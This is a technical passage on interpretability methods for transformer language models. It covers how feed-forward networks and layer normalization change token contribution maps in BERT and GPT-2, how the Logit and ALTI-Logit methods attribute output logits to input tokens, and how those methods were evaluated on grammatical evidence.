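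The treatment of the activation matters less where a feed-forward network is close to linear. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced feed-forward networks in GPT-2 Medium, one at a time, with the best-fitting linear map. In layers 2 to 15, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.6–2.5%. A linear map can still favor some tokens over others, but its output can be split into each token's contribution without any special method. The result does not hold for all decoders. In Pythia-160M, the same replacement in one layer raised perplexity by 118%.

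### What the change score measures

The thirteen models were six sizes of BERT, three more copies of BERT-base with different random seeds, two sizes of RoBERTa, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. Kobayashi and colleagues used the 992 Wikipedia passages from their earlier work and 872 sentences from film reviews. For each text, they built contribution maps, which are tables where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the length of token *j*'s transformed vector at position *i*. They made one map for the attention block and another after each later component.

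The change score for a component is

$$1 - \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between all the entries of the map before the component and all the entries after it. A score of 0 means that the component left the order of the entries as it was, and a score of 1 means that the two orders are unrelated. The published figures are averages over texts.

The change score measures something different from the mixing ratio. If a component halved every contribution from context and left each token's own part unchanged, the ratio would fall sharply, but the change score could still be zero as long as the tokens' own parts were already the largest entries in the map. The change scores therefore don't provide a figure for GPT-2 that is comparable to BERT's 19%.

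| | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, mean change | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization, mean change | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Feed-forward network, ignoring 1% of dimensions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Layers where the feed-forward network changes most | 3 and 9–11 | early layers |
| Position of the normalization | after the feed-forward network | before the feed-forward network |

Kobayashi and colleagues describe the averages for the two models as similar. The normalization figures need some care because the score compares contributions across positions as well as within each one. Normalization divides everything at a position by that position's standard deviation, which can raise or lower all of its entries relative to those of other positions without changing which tokens matter most there. Part of the 0.38 may come from this rescaling, since vectors in GPT-2's residual stream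 can differ widely in length. The same division cancels out of the mixing ratio.

The causal mask could also have distorted the comparison. It stops each position from attending to later ones, so almost half of GPT-2's map is zero before and after every component. Counting these zeros as ties would have capped the score at about 0.29. GPT-2's average for normalization is 0.38, which implies that the calculation left them out.

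### Where the influential feed-forward networks lie

Kobayashi and colleagues report that BERT and GPT-2 differ in the effect of the residual connection around the feed-forward network and in the depth at which the influential feed-forward networks lie. They leave the cause of both differences to future work. The difference in depth also appears in the other models they tested. Feed-forward changes are larger in the middle and late layers of the masked models, and in the early layers of GPT-2 and OPT.

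In GPT-2's first layers, much of this work appears to be assembling words and phrases. To see which connections the feed-forward network strengthens, Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the map before it from the map after it and listed the pairs of tokens that gained most. The top pairs include "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning" in layer 1, and "rather" with "than" and "turning" with "into" in layer 3. BERT's early layers also strengthen connections between pieces of the same word. In GPT-2's late layers, the pairs are much harder to interpret ("operational" with "not", "stress" with a colon). Frequent co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the pattern, at least in BERT-base, where the gains had a rank correlation of only 0.06–0.14 with how strongly two tokens are associated in Wikipedia. The grouping of pairs into linguistic types is less certain, because it is based on 50 pairs per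 layer that one of the researchers labeled by hand.

Influential feed-forward networks in early layers are probably not typical of decoders. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, estimated the strongest push that each layer's feed-forward network can give to any vector of length 1, and compared it with an upper bound on the push from attention. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture, the feed-forward estimate exceeded the bound in several early layers. In Pythia-410M, it did so in a few middle layers and again near the end. In TinyLlama, a small model built like Llama, it was low through much of the network and came close to the bound in the last layer. These estimates are maximums over all possible directions, and the vectors of real text may rarely come near them. The paper's further experiments suggest that the feed-forward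 network dominates only in small regions.

A large change also isn't necessarily important. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained Llama-style decoders from scratch, removing the feed-forward network from some layers and enlarging it in the others to keep the parameter count the same. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, concentrating the feed-forward networks in the middle 70% of layers improved the average benchmark score by 1.29% over the standard design, compared with 0.69% when they were concentrated at the start and 0.52% at the end. Across their smaller models, the first and last layers consistently scored below average in importance, and the most important layers were 3–10 of 12, 7–18 of 24 and 5–28 of 40.

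These results only partly conflict with GPT-2's change scores. Ikeda and colleagues' models never had feed-forward networks in the early layers, so they could learn to do without them. If early networks mainly join pieces of words, for example, later ones might do this instead. Their importance scores are also approximate, because they divide each loss in performance equally among all the layers without a feed-forward network. But the experiment shows that a model trained with a different layout can do without the early feed-forward networks, however much the ones in GPT-2 rearrange contributions.

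### How the residual connection and normalization undo the change

To find out how much of the feed-forward network's effect remains after later steps, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map just before the network with the maps after the network, after its residual connection and after the next normalization. In GPT-2 they used the normalization at the start of the following layer because the next attention step receives its output. In both BERT and GPT-2, the score was high after the feed-forward network and low again after the normalization.

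This is partly because, in most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two restores much of the earlier balance between tokens. The difference in length is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the feed-forward network also changes the map most.

The learned weights in layer normalization remove more of the change. The feed-forward output has very large values in a few dimensions, and the weights of the next normalization tend to be small in those dimensions. In the layers where the feed-forward network has a relatively large effect, the correlation between the weight and the average size of the output ranges from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. The evidence from RoBERTa is less clear. In RoBERTa-large, the ordinary correlation ranges from −0.02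 to −0.28, although the rank correlation is stronger, at −0.46 to −0.56.

To test how much these dimensions matter, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of each contribution without the seven of 768 dimensions (1%) that had the smallest normalization weights. In BERT, this cut the feed-forward network's mean change score of 0.21 to 0.09. GPT-2's score, which had been 0.15, dropped to only 0.02. Nearly all of the measured change in GPT-2 therefore depends on seven dimensions.

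Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these dimensions hold "flags" for possible changes in how tokens combine, which the normalization usually overrides. A less interesting explanation is that norms give great weight to a few very large values, as Ferrando and colleagues had objected in their work on BERT. The ranking of contributions may then change a good deal while the other 761 dimensions stay almost the same. One could test between these explanations by altering the seven dimensions in a running model and checking whether its predictions change.

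The cancellation is also less permanent in GPT-2 than in BERT. GPT-2's normalization does not change the residual stream, so the large values remain there, and later layers, each with its own normalization weights, can still use them.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The eleven masked models are all post-norm, can attend in both directions and were trained to recover hidden tokens, whereas the two causal models are pre-norm, can attend only backward and were trained to predict the next token. Any of these differences, or the differences in training data and vocabulary, could explain where the influential feed-forward networks lie. The masked models have between two and 24 layers, but the causal models are both small and almost the same size, so the results cannot show how the pattern changes in larger decoders.

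An older experiment controlled for more of these factors. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers with the same architecture, data and starting weights on different tasks, then estimated how much information each layer's vector retained about the token at that position. In the model that predicted the next token, this information declined with depth. In the masked model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Since normalization, size and data were the same, the difference must come from the task or the causal mask. The experiment can't separate their effects because only the next-token model had a causal mask.

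Newer models allow a better-controlled comparison. The encoders and decoders in the Ettin suite, presented in *Seq vs Seq* (2025), share their architecture, data and training recipe, so comparing them would remove differences in normalization and size. Some of them also switched to the other task partway through training. In one experiment, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) takes a small Gemma 3 decoder, removes the causal mask, trains it to fill in hidden tokens and then restores the mask, keeping all the weights. Measuring the same weights with and without the mask could help separate the mask's effect from that of the training task.

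### Why low mixing needs another explanation in a decoder

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) explained BERT's low mixing ratio by its training task, in which the model mostly has to reproduce tokens it can already see. This explanation cannot apply to GPT-2, because no position has to reproduce its own token. The vector at position *i* begins as the embedding of token *i* and has to end as a prediction of token *i* + 1. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* that this creates a conflict, because the residual connection carries the current token forward while training rewards the model for predicting the next one.

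They located the change by decoding each layer's vector directly into vocabulary tokens, as if it were the final layer's output, and checking whether the five best matches included the current token or the next one. Across 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia, the change in Gemma-2-2B came at around layer 17 of 26. In one passage containing the phrase "musical chord", the vector at "musical" decodes to "musical" through layer 20 and to "instrument" from layer 21. At many other positions, the middle layers decode to nothing meaningful. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B show a similar transition at other depths. The method detects only what lies in the direction of a vocabulary token, so a prediction could form earlier in another direction without being detected.

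Keeping the current token for so long can still help a decoder, because the last word is often a strong clue to the next. Voita and colleagues also point out that each vector in a language model both predicts the next token and supplies information that later positions use to build their own vectors. A vector that dropped its token too early would be less useful to those positions.

To test whether carrying the current token forward does harm, Lys and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and weakened the residual connection. When they weakened it at one fixed layer at a time, the first layer gave a consistent improvement. When the model could learn where to weaken it, it learned to do so at the last layer, and its scores on four text benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The last layer makes sense if the current token is kept partly for later positions to use,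 because no information moves between positions after that layer's attention. This doesn't explain the improvement at the first layer. The gains are small, and weakening the residual at the last layer also reduces all the context gathered so far, so the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from keeping the current token.

### How small amounts of mixing add up

Mixing accumulates over the layers of a decoder, as it does in BERT. The mixing ratio counts everything earlier layers added to the stream as the token's own part, so the final vector can consist mostly of context even if the ratio is low in every layer. The prediction can also form while individual updates are small. Csordás and colleagues found that updates shrink relative to the stream from around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, and in Gemma-2-2B the change to predicting the next token happens after the middle.

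Balogh measures GPT-2 Medium directly, splitting the vector at each position into the token's embedding and everything else. The embedding has a length of about 3.1 throughout. The rest, which Balogh calls the contextual contribution, grows in length from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23, or from about two to about three times the embedding's length. The two point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which Balogh takes as a sign that context overwrites the token's identity.

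These figures probably overstate the role of context. "Everything else" includes what a token draws from itself through attention and what the feed-forward networks compute from it, and neither comes from another token. For example, when a feed-forward network retrieves a fact about the word "Paris", the result adds to the contextual part even if no other word influenced the retrieval.

It is also uncertain which vector Balogh measured. The method section defines the feed-forward input as the vector after normalization, and subtracting an unnormalized embedding from that would mix two scales. The lengths also suggest a normalized vector. Combining the two parts at the reported angle gives a total length of about 6.0 in layer 1 and 9.1 in layer 23, or growth of about 1.9% per layer. Heimersheim and Turner found more than twice that rate, about 4.5%, through most of GPT-2 XL's depth. At layer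 23 the total is also almost perpendicular to the embedding. If the vector came from the raw residual stream, later updates must have almost completely removed the embedding's direction. If it came after normalization, the negative cosine would show very little, because subtracting the embedding from any unrelated vector of that length would give a cosine of about −0.32.

Balogh also ran a test that depends less on absolute lengths, training simple classifiers to predict at which positions a linear map could replace a feed-forward network. Each classifier used either the whole vector, the embedding or the contextual part. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the embedding and the contextual part scored about the same in layer 1 (0.533 and 0.538). In layer 23, the contextual part scored 0.605, almost the same as the whole vector (0.609), while the embedding scored 0.567. All of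 these classifiers are weak, but the embedding falls further behind with depth, as expected if the layers gradually add information that the original token did not contain.

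## ALTI-Logit: tracing contributions from GPT-2's layers to its output logits

Mixing ratios and contribution maps show how much of a vector in GPT-2 comes from each token, but not which next word that token makes more likely. Ferrando and colleagues' 2023 paper, which worked out the pre-norm split, introduced two methods, Logit and ALTI-Logit, that measure contributions in logits instead of lengths. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit usually ranked the word that should grammatically determine the prediction higher than older methods did. But it traces only what attention adds, and a match with grammar does not prove the model relied on that word.

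### From lengths to logits

The matrix $U$ turns the last layer's vector into logits and has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of a token *w* is the dot product of that vector with the column $U_w$, so it depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. Suppose $U_w$ is $(1, 0)$ for "has" and $(0, 1)$ for "have". An earlier token that contributes $(0, 5)$ adds nothing to the logit of "has" and 5 to that of "have". A token that contributes $(2, 0)$ adds 2 to the logit of "has", and one that contributes $(-3, 0)$ subtracts 3. Ranking the three by length gives 5, 3 and 2, which puts the only token that raises the logit of "has" last.

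ALTI, the distance-based measure that the same group had tested on BERT, accounts for direction, but only relative to the attention block's output. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the model, so it cannot explain each possible output separately. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible output tokens, so a single ranking of the input for all of them is of limited use.

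### The Logit method

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final vector at the predicting position *t* is

$$x_t^L = x_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{ATTN}_t^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{FF}_t^l.$$

Here $x_t^0$ is the initial embedding and $L$ the number of layers. Multiplying both sides by $U_w$ splits the logit in the same way:

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_{l} \mathrm{ATTN}_t^l\, U_w + \sum_{l} \mathrm{FF}_t^l\, U_w.$$

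Each term is a number of logits that one component adds or removes. The attention output is itself a sum of transformed vectors $T_t^l(x_j^{l-1})$, one for each position *j* up to *t*, plus an offset. The vector at position *j* therefore changes the logit in layer *l* by

$$\Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j} = T_t^l(x_j^{l-1})\,U_w.$$

Keeping only one head's part of $T$ gives that head's contribution. Unlike lengths, contributions can be negative, so contributions of +4 and −4 logits add up to zero.

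The Logit method adds up the contributions of each position over all layers:

$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow j} = \sum_{l} \Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}.$$

It then treats the total for position *j* as the contribution of the input token at that position. Researchers still use this kind of sum. For example, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits a logit by head and source position to compare the contributions of two parts of a prompt.

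The equations leave out the layer normalization that GPT-2 applies just before $U$. This is easy to correct if the normalization's standard deviation is frozen. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rest of a normalization can be folded into the matrix that follows it. Dividing by the frozen standard deviation then scales every contribution by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

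Freezing matters more if we want to know what would happen without a component. Removing a head's output also changes the standard deviation, which rescales everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* for every head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's frozen contribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again. The difference averaged 49% of the size of the actual change. It was zero in a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to work with fixed constants in place of the standard deviations.

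The error could be smaller for the difference between two words' logits. Rescaling the final vector multiplies the difference and both logits by the same factor, and the difference is often much smaller than either logit.

### Tracking the mixing

The Logit method assumes that the vector at each position still represents its original token in every layer, but this is no longer true in the middle of the network. For example, a late head may copy information from the position of "the" that came from a noun several layers earlier. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each logit contribution among the input tokens that contributed to the vector.

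The shares come from ALTI. Let $y_i$ be the attention block's output at position *i*, and $F_i(x_j)$ the part that comes from position *j*. In GPT-2, $y_i$ is the residual stream after attention, and the token's own part includes the residual vector. ALTI first measures how far each part lies from the output:

$$d_{i,j} = \|y_i - F_i(x_j)\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The closer a part is to the output, the larger its coefficient:

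$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{i,k})}.$$

The coefficients for each position are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the token's own part is $(4, 1)$ and two earlier tokens, A and B, contribute $(2, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$. The output is $(6, 2)$, which has an $\ell_1$ norm of 8. The parts' $\ell_1$ distances from the output are 3, 7 and 6. Subtracting these from 8 gives scores of 5, 1 and 2, so the coefficients are 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. A's vector has a slightly greater Euclidean length than B's (2.24 against 2), but B gets twice the share because A's second coordinate has the opposite sign to the output's.

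A part that points entirely away from the output gets a coefficient of zero. This prevents negative shares, but it also means that a token can remove something from the residual stream and get no share for it.

ALTI's advantage over vector norms comes mostly from using distance, and less from measuring it with $\|\cdot\|_1$. Deleting the tokens that ALTI ranked highest in film reviews lowered BERT's predicted probability by 0.317 on average. The average drop was 0.300 when the ranking used Euclidean distance instead, and 0.134 when it used vector norms.

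The next step is rollout. If $C^l$ is the matrix of coefficients for layer *l*, then

$$M^{l-1} = C^{l-1}\, C^{l-2} \cdots C^{1}$$

gives the makeup of the vectors that enter layer *l*. Its entry $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the share of input token *s* in the vector at position *j*. Before the first layer nothing has mixed, so $M^0$ is the identity matrix. ALTI-Logit multiplies each logit contribution by these shares and adds up the results:

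$$\Delta_{w\leftarrow s} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\ \sum_{j\le t} \Delta^l_{w\leftarrow j}\; m_{j,s}^{l-1}.$$

If no mixing took place, every $M$ would be the identity matrix and the result would be the same as with the Logit method.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the prediction of "time". In some layer, the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 logits. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives

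$$10\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 4\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} = 6 \text{ logits}.$$

The other 8 logits go to the other words in the two vectors. If the text is "Once upon a", the second position can draw only on "Once" and "upon", so "Once" receives the remaining 5 of the 10 logits. The remaining 3 of the 4 are divided between "Once" and "a". The example does not specify how, but if "a" makes up half of its own vector and "Once" a quarter, the full calculation is

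$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is still 14. The Logit method would have given 10 to "upon", 4 to "a" and nothing to "Once".

This redistribution assumes that a token's share of a vector equals its share of the logits that the vector produces, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the vector at some position is half "report" and half "about", and a head uses only its information about whether the subject is singular. All the resulting support for "has" comes from "report", but ALTI-Logit gives half to each word. It would also give a positive amount to a token whose part of the vector reduces support for "has". With attention weights and normalization frozen, the transformed vectors give the exact number of logits that each intermediate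 vector adds. The division among input tokens is an estimate, and any error in the coefficients carries over from layer to layer.

### Contrastive explanations

A word's logit is hard to interpret on its own. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences:

$$\log \frac{P(w)}{P(f)} = \mathrm{logit}_w - \mathrm{logit}_f.$$

A token might therefore add 5 logits to "barking" without making it any more likely than its competitors.

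In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed asking why a model prefers one word, the target, to a particular alternative, the foil. Their example is the text "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually highlights the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word rules out most words that are not verbs ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain the choice of verb. The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

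With Logit and ALTI-Logit, a contrastive score is a simple subtraction:

$$\Delta_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta_{w\leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f\leftarrow s}.$$

This is the same as projecting each transformed vector onto $U_w - U_f$. Anything that raises both words' logits equally cancels, including the general preference for a verb in the example above.

### How the methods did on grammatical evidence

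Ferrando and colleagues tested contrastive explanations on sentences in which the grammatically correct word depends on an earlier word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb is "has" rather than "have" because "report" is singular. They used nine sets from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ in one grammatical point. They dropped two other sets that Yin and Neubig had used, because sentences such as "Many people have" contain two clues to the verb and the model could use either.

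They added four sets of subject-verb agreement sentences with misleading nouns between subject and verb, and one set for indirect-object identification, such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the right continuation is "Evelyn". They tested GPT-2 Small, Large and XL (124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), OPT (125 million), and the multilingual model BLOOM in two sizes (560 million and 1.1 billion).

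The score is the mean reciprocal rank. For each sentence, the method ranks the input tokens from highest to lowest, and the sentence scores 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence token. A method scores 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The score for a random order depends on the number of tokens and is about 0.7 in the shorter BLiMP sentences.

Three older methods served as baselines, all in contrastive form. Erasure removes one token at a time and measures the change in the model's preference for the target over the foil. The gradient norm measures how sensitive that preference is to small changes in a token's embedding. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which gives the score a sign. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Small and the two new methods' scores for GPT-2 XL. Distance is the average number of tokens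 back from the predicted word to the evidence.

| Test | Distance | Random, Small | Best baseline, Small | Logit, Small | ALTI-Logit, Small | Logit, XL | ALTI-Logit, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender (herself/himself) | 3.2 | 0.699 | 0.959 (erasure) | 0.827 | 0.964 | 0.790 | 0.974 |
| Pronoun number (herself/themselves) | 3.2 | 0.716 | 0.963 (erasure) | 0.817 | 0.976 | 0.777 | 0.964 |
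| Verb needing a living agent (hated by the teachers/pie) | 3.3 | 0.381 | 0.751 (gradient norm) | 0.386 | 0.499 | 0.368 | 0.514 |
| Determiner and noun | 1 | 0.459 | 0.387 (gradient × input) | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.655 | 0.539 |
| Determiner and irregular noun | 1 | 0.466 | 0.432 (gradient × input) | 0.711 | 0.637 | 0.598 | 0.524 |
| Determiner, adjective and noun | 2.1 | 0.397 | 0.610 (erasure) | 0.951 | 0.807 | 0.932 | 0.615 |
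| Determiner, adjective and irregular noun | 2.1 | 0.406 | 0.659 (erasure) | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.874 | 0.529 |
| "Even" with also/ever | 3.2 | 0.599 | 0.785 (gradient norm) | 0.445 | 0.417 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Verb after a misleading noun | 3.9 | 0.488 | 0.617 (gradient norm) | 0.802 | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Subject-verb agreement, set 1 | 8 | 0.333 | 0.432 (gradient norm) | 0.558 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.638 |
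| Subject-verb agreement, set 2 | 11.6 | 0.292 | 0.425 (erasure) | 0.570 | 0.606 | 0.558 | 0.646 |
| Subject-verb agreement, set 3 | 12.9 | 0.259 | 0.510 (gradient norm) | 0.459 | 0.603 | 0.455 | 0.678 |
| Subject-verb agreement, set 4 | 16.4 | 0.249 | 0.433 (gradient norm) | 0.454 | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.625 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 0.245 | 0.865 (erasure) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ALTI-Logit and Logit align better with the evidence than the baselines in most individual comparisons, but Ferrando and colleagues' conclusion that both "consistently align better" is too strong. In GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit beats all three baselines on 12 of the 14 tests, and Logit does so on nine. In GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit wins nine and ties one, while Erasure does better on the two tests with an adjective, scoring 0.631 and 0.644.

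In both models, the gradient norm performs best on "even" and on verbs that need a living agent, possibly because it has no sign. If the evidence favors the foil, a signed method ranks that evidence near the bottom, whereas the gradient norm can still rank it first.

Tracking the mixing helps most when the evidence is far away. On the four agreement sets, ALTI-Logit outscored Logit in GPT-2 XL by 0.07 and 0.09 at distances of 8 and 11.6, and by more than 0.2 at the two longest distances. In all six models, ALTI-Logit scored higher than every other method on subject-verb agreement. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) later found mistakes in the labels of these four sets, which made the absolute scores too low.

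ALTI-Logit's advantage over Logit at long distances makes sense if information about the subject has spread to the words in between by the time a late layer uses it. Logit then assigns the contribution to those words, while ALTI-Logit can trace it back to the subject.

Tracking the mixing makes attributions less accurate when the evidence is close. Logit beats ALTI-Logit on all four determiner tests in both models, by as much as 0.345 in GPT-2 XL. In "scared these", the determiner is at the predicting position. The contribution from that position's own vector probably does come mostly from "these", but ALTI-Logit assigns part of it to earlier words. Distance doesn't fully explain the results, however, because Logit also ranks the indirect object first every time, even though it is almost 15 tokens back. A name is easy to locate if its information stays at its own position until a late head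 copies it.

### Where in the network the evidence acts

ALTI-Logit calculates contributions for each layer, so it also shows in which layers the evidence directly affects the output. Attention tends to change the preference for the right word most in the layers where ALTI-Logit's ranking best matches the evidence. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the peaks for a verb after a misleading noun are in layers 28, 35 and 40. On the longer agreement sentences and on indirect objects, both the match with the evidence and the size of the changes increase toward the last layers. Ferrando and colleagues take this to mean that the models solve these tasks only after gathering enough context.

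The late peaks may also come partly from the measure itself. It counts only what attention adds at the predicting position in a form that $U$ converts directly into logits. An early layer that identifies the subject noun influences the prediction through later layers, but it may change the logits little directly. The norms of attention outputs also grow through much of GPT-2 XL, which allows larger logit changes in later layers.

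On the indirect-object task, ALTI-Logit can be compared with experiments that change the model's activations. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads in GPT-2 Small that directly affect the choice between the two names. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with what that head computes when the sentence has three unrelated names instead. Doing this to heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the layer number comes first) sharply lowered the model's preference for the right name, while doing it to 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

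Wang and colleagues call the first group name movers. These heads attend strongly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. In a test on names in general, the name they attended to was among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The second group, the negative name movers, lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

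The logit contributions show the same pattern. In GPT-2 Small, Ferrando and colleagues found large changes from the indirect object in layers 10 and 11. They number layers from 1 and Wang and colleagues number them from 0, so these layers contain the three name movers and one of the two negative name movers. In an example with a choice between "Angie" and "Yvette", the indirect object's contribution through the name movers increased the correct name's lead, while its contribution through the negative name mover reduced it.

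This is the best evidence that the contributions reflect what the heads do, because Wang and colleagues identified the heads by intervening in the model. But it supports only part of ALTI-Logit, because each head's contribution comes from the vectors that enter its layer, before ALTI divides them among input tokens. The indirect-object scores don't test that division either, since Logit and ALTI-Logit both reach 1.000.

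### What frozen attention and feed-forward networks leave out

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to recognize that "John" appears twice and therefore choose "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that some heads detect the repetition and others use it to turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Logit and ALTI-Logit treat the attention weights as constants, so they can measure what the name movers copy from "Mary" but not how the second "John" helps direct their attention there. The perfect score also depends on the choice of evidence, because the test counts only the first mention of the indirect object.

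Feed-forward networks leave a larger gap. If we set aside the offsets and the final normalization, the full account of a logit is

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_s \Delta_{w\leftarrow s} + \sum_l \mathrm{FF}_t^l\,U_w.$$

ALTI-Logit divides only the middle term among the input tokens. The feed-forward term stays at the predicting position, even when a network there is responding to information that attention brought from an earlier word. According to Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit is the only method they compared that cuts off the flow of information this way. If attention adds 2 logits to a word's lead and the feed-forward networks add 4, the scores for the input tokens account for a third of the lead.

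Ferrando and colleagues' own analysis shows that this can matter. They split each feed-forward output into one vector per neuron and measured how much each vector changes the preference for the right word. Only a few neurons consistently helped. In GPT-2 Small, neuron 3038 in layer 11 favors plural nouns after "these" or "those". Neuron 2187 in layer 12, the last layer, favors a singular verb when the subject is singular.

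The second neuron acts at the predicting position, which may be many words after the subject, so attention must have carried information about the subject there before the neuron could respond to it. ALTI-Logit still credits the subject with none of the logits that the neuron adds. The agreement scores therefore measure how well the method ranks the direct contributions of attention, and the ranking could change if the feed-forward contributions were included.

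Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small can't do the indirect-object task if they remove all the feed-forward networks after the first layer. It still did the task well when they removed any single network other than the first layer's. An account of attention alone is therefore incomplete, even for a task that seems to depend mostly on attention heads. These results don't measure how much the networks add directly to the logits, because their outputs also feed into later heads.

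### Does agreement with grammar show what the model used?

The tests assume that a model that gets the grammar right relies on the word a linguist would point to. Yin and Neubig describe their evidence as the words they believe in advance should matter. A model could instead pick the right verb from another clue, such as a phrase that was common in its training data. An accurate explanation would then score worse than one that always highlighted the subject.

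For example, ALTI-Logit scores 0.417 on "even" in GPT-2 Small, well below the 0.599 for a random order. Either the method misses the influence of "even", or GPT-2 Small chooses between "also" and "ever" mostly on other grounds. The score alone doesn't show which. In GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit scores 0.711 against 0.594 for a random order. The larger model could be making more use of "even", or the method could be better at detecting its influence there.

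Erasure changes the input and runs the model again, yet on determiners right before the noun it scores only 0.350 in GPT-2 Small, below the 0.459 of a random order. If "these" decides between "children" and "child", removing it should usually have the largest effect. But removing it also makes the sentence odd in other ways, and the model's response to that oddness could hide the determiner's effect. The low score therefore does not prove either that the determiner matters little or that erasure is the less accurate method.

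Ferrando and colleagues report one link between these contributions and the model's behavior. In GPT-2 XL, the evidence tends to add less to the right word's lead when the model makes a mistake than when it answers correctly, as one would expect if the evidence matters. But the lead is partly made up of these contributions, so the two would be somewhat associated even if ALTI-Logit divided the contributions among tokens inaccurately. A stronger test would alter the evidence and check whether the lead changes by about the amount that ALTI-Logit assigns to that evidence.

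The sentences are also simple and all in English. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for more varied text, and they recommend using ALTI-Logit for debugging, alongside other methods. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) paired it with erasure to study how language models translate ambiguous pronouns, because explanation methods often disagree.

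## Splitting a prediction exactly among all earlier tokens

ALTI-Logit only estimates each input token's share of the vectors it traces, and it doesn't trace what the feed-forward networks add. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) avoids both problems by carrying a separate vector for every input token through every layer to the logits. These vectors and one vector of leftover offsets add up exactly to the model's output. On a small OPT model, the method mainly identified earlier words that often occur with the predicted word or that repeat it. But the output can be divided exactly in other ways too, and no such division shows what the model would predict without a given token.

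### One vector for each input token

Oh and Schuler write the vector at position *i* as

$$x_i = \sum_{k\le i} x_{i,k} + b_i,$$

where $x_{i,k}$ is the part that comes from input token *k*, and the bias vector $b_i$ collects the learned offsets, which belong to no token. Before the first layer, the only part at each position is the embedding of the token there. All the other parts and the bias vector are zero.

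Each layer then updates every part separately. Normalization turns $x_{i,k}$ into $n_{i,k}$ using the standard deviation of the whole vector, as in the BERT analysis.

Attention collects token *k*'s parts from every position that they have reached so far:

$$a_{i,k} = \sum_h \sum_{j=k}^{i} \alpha^h_{i,j}\; n_{j,k}\, W^h_V W^h_O.$$

This inner sum is the main difference from ALTI-Logit. In the earlier example of a vector that mixes "report" and "about", the head's matrices act on the two parts separately, so "report" gets all the resulting support for "has" instead of half.

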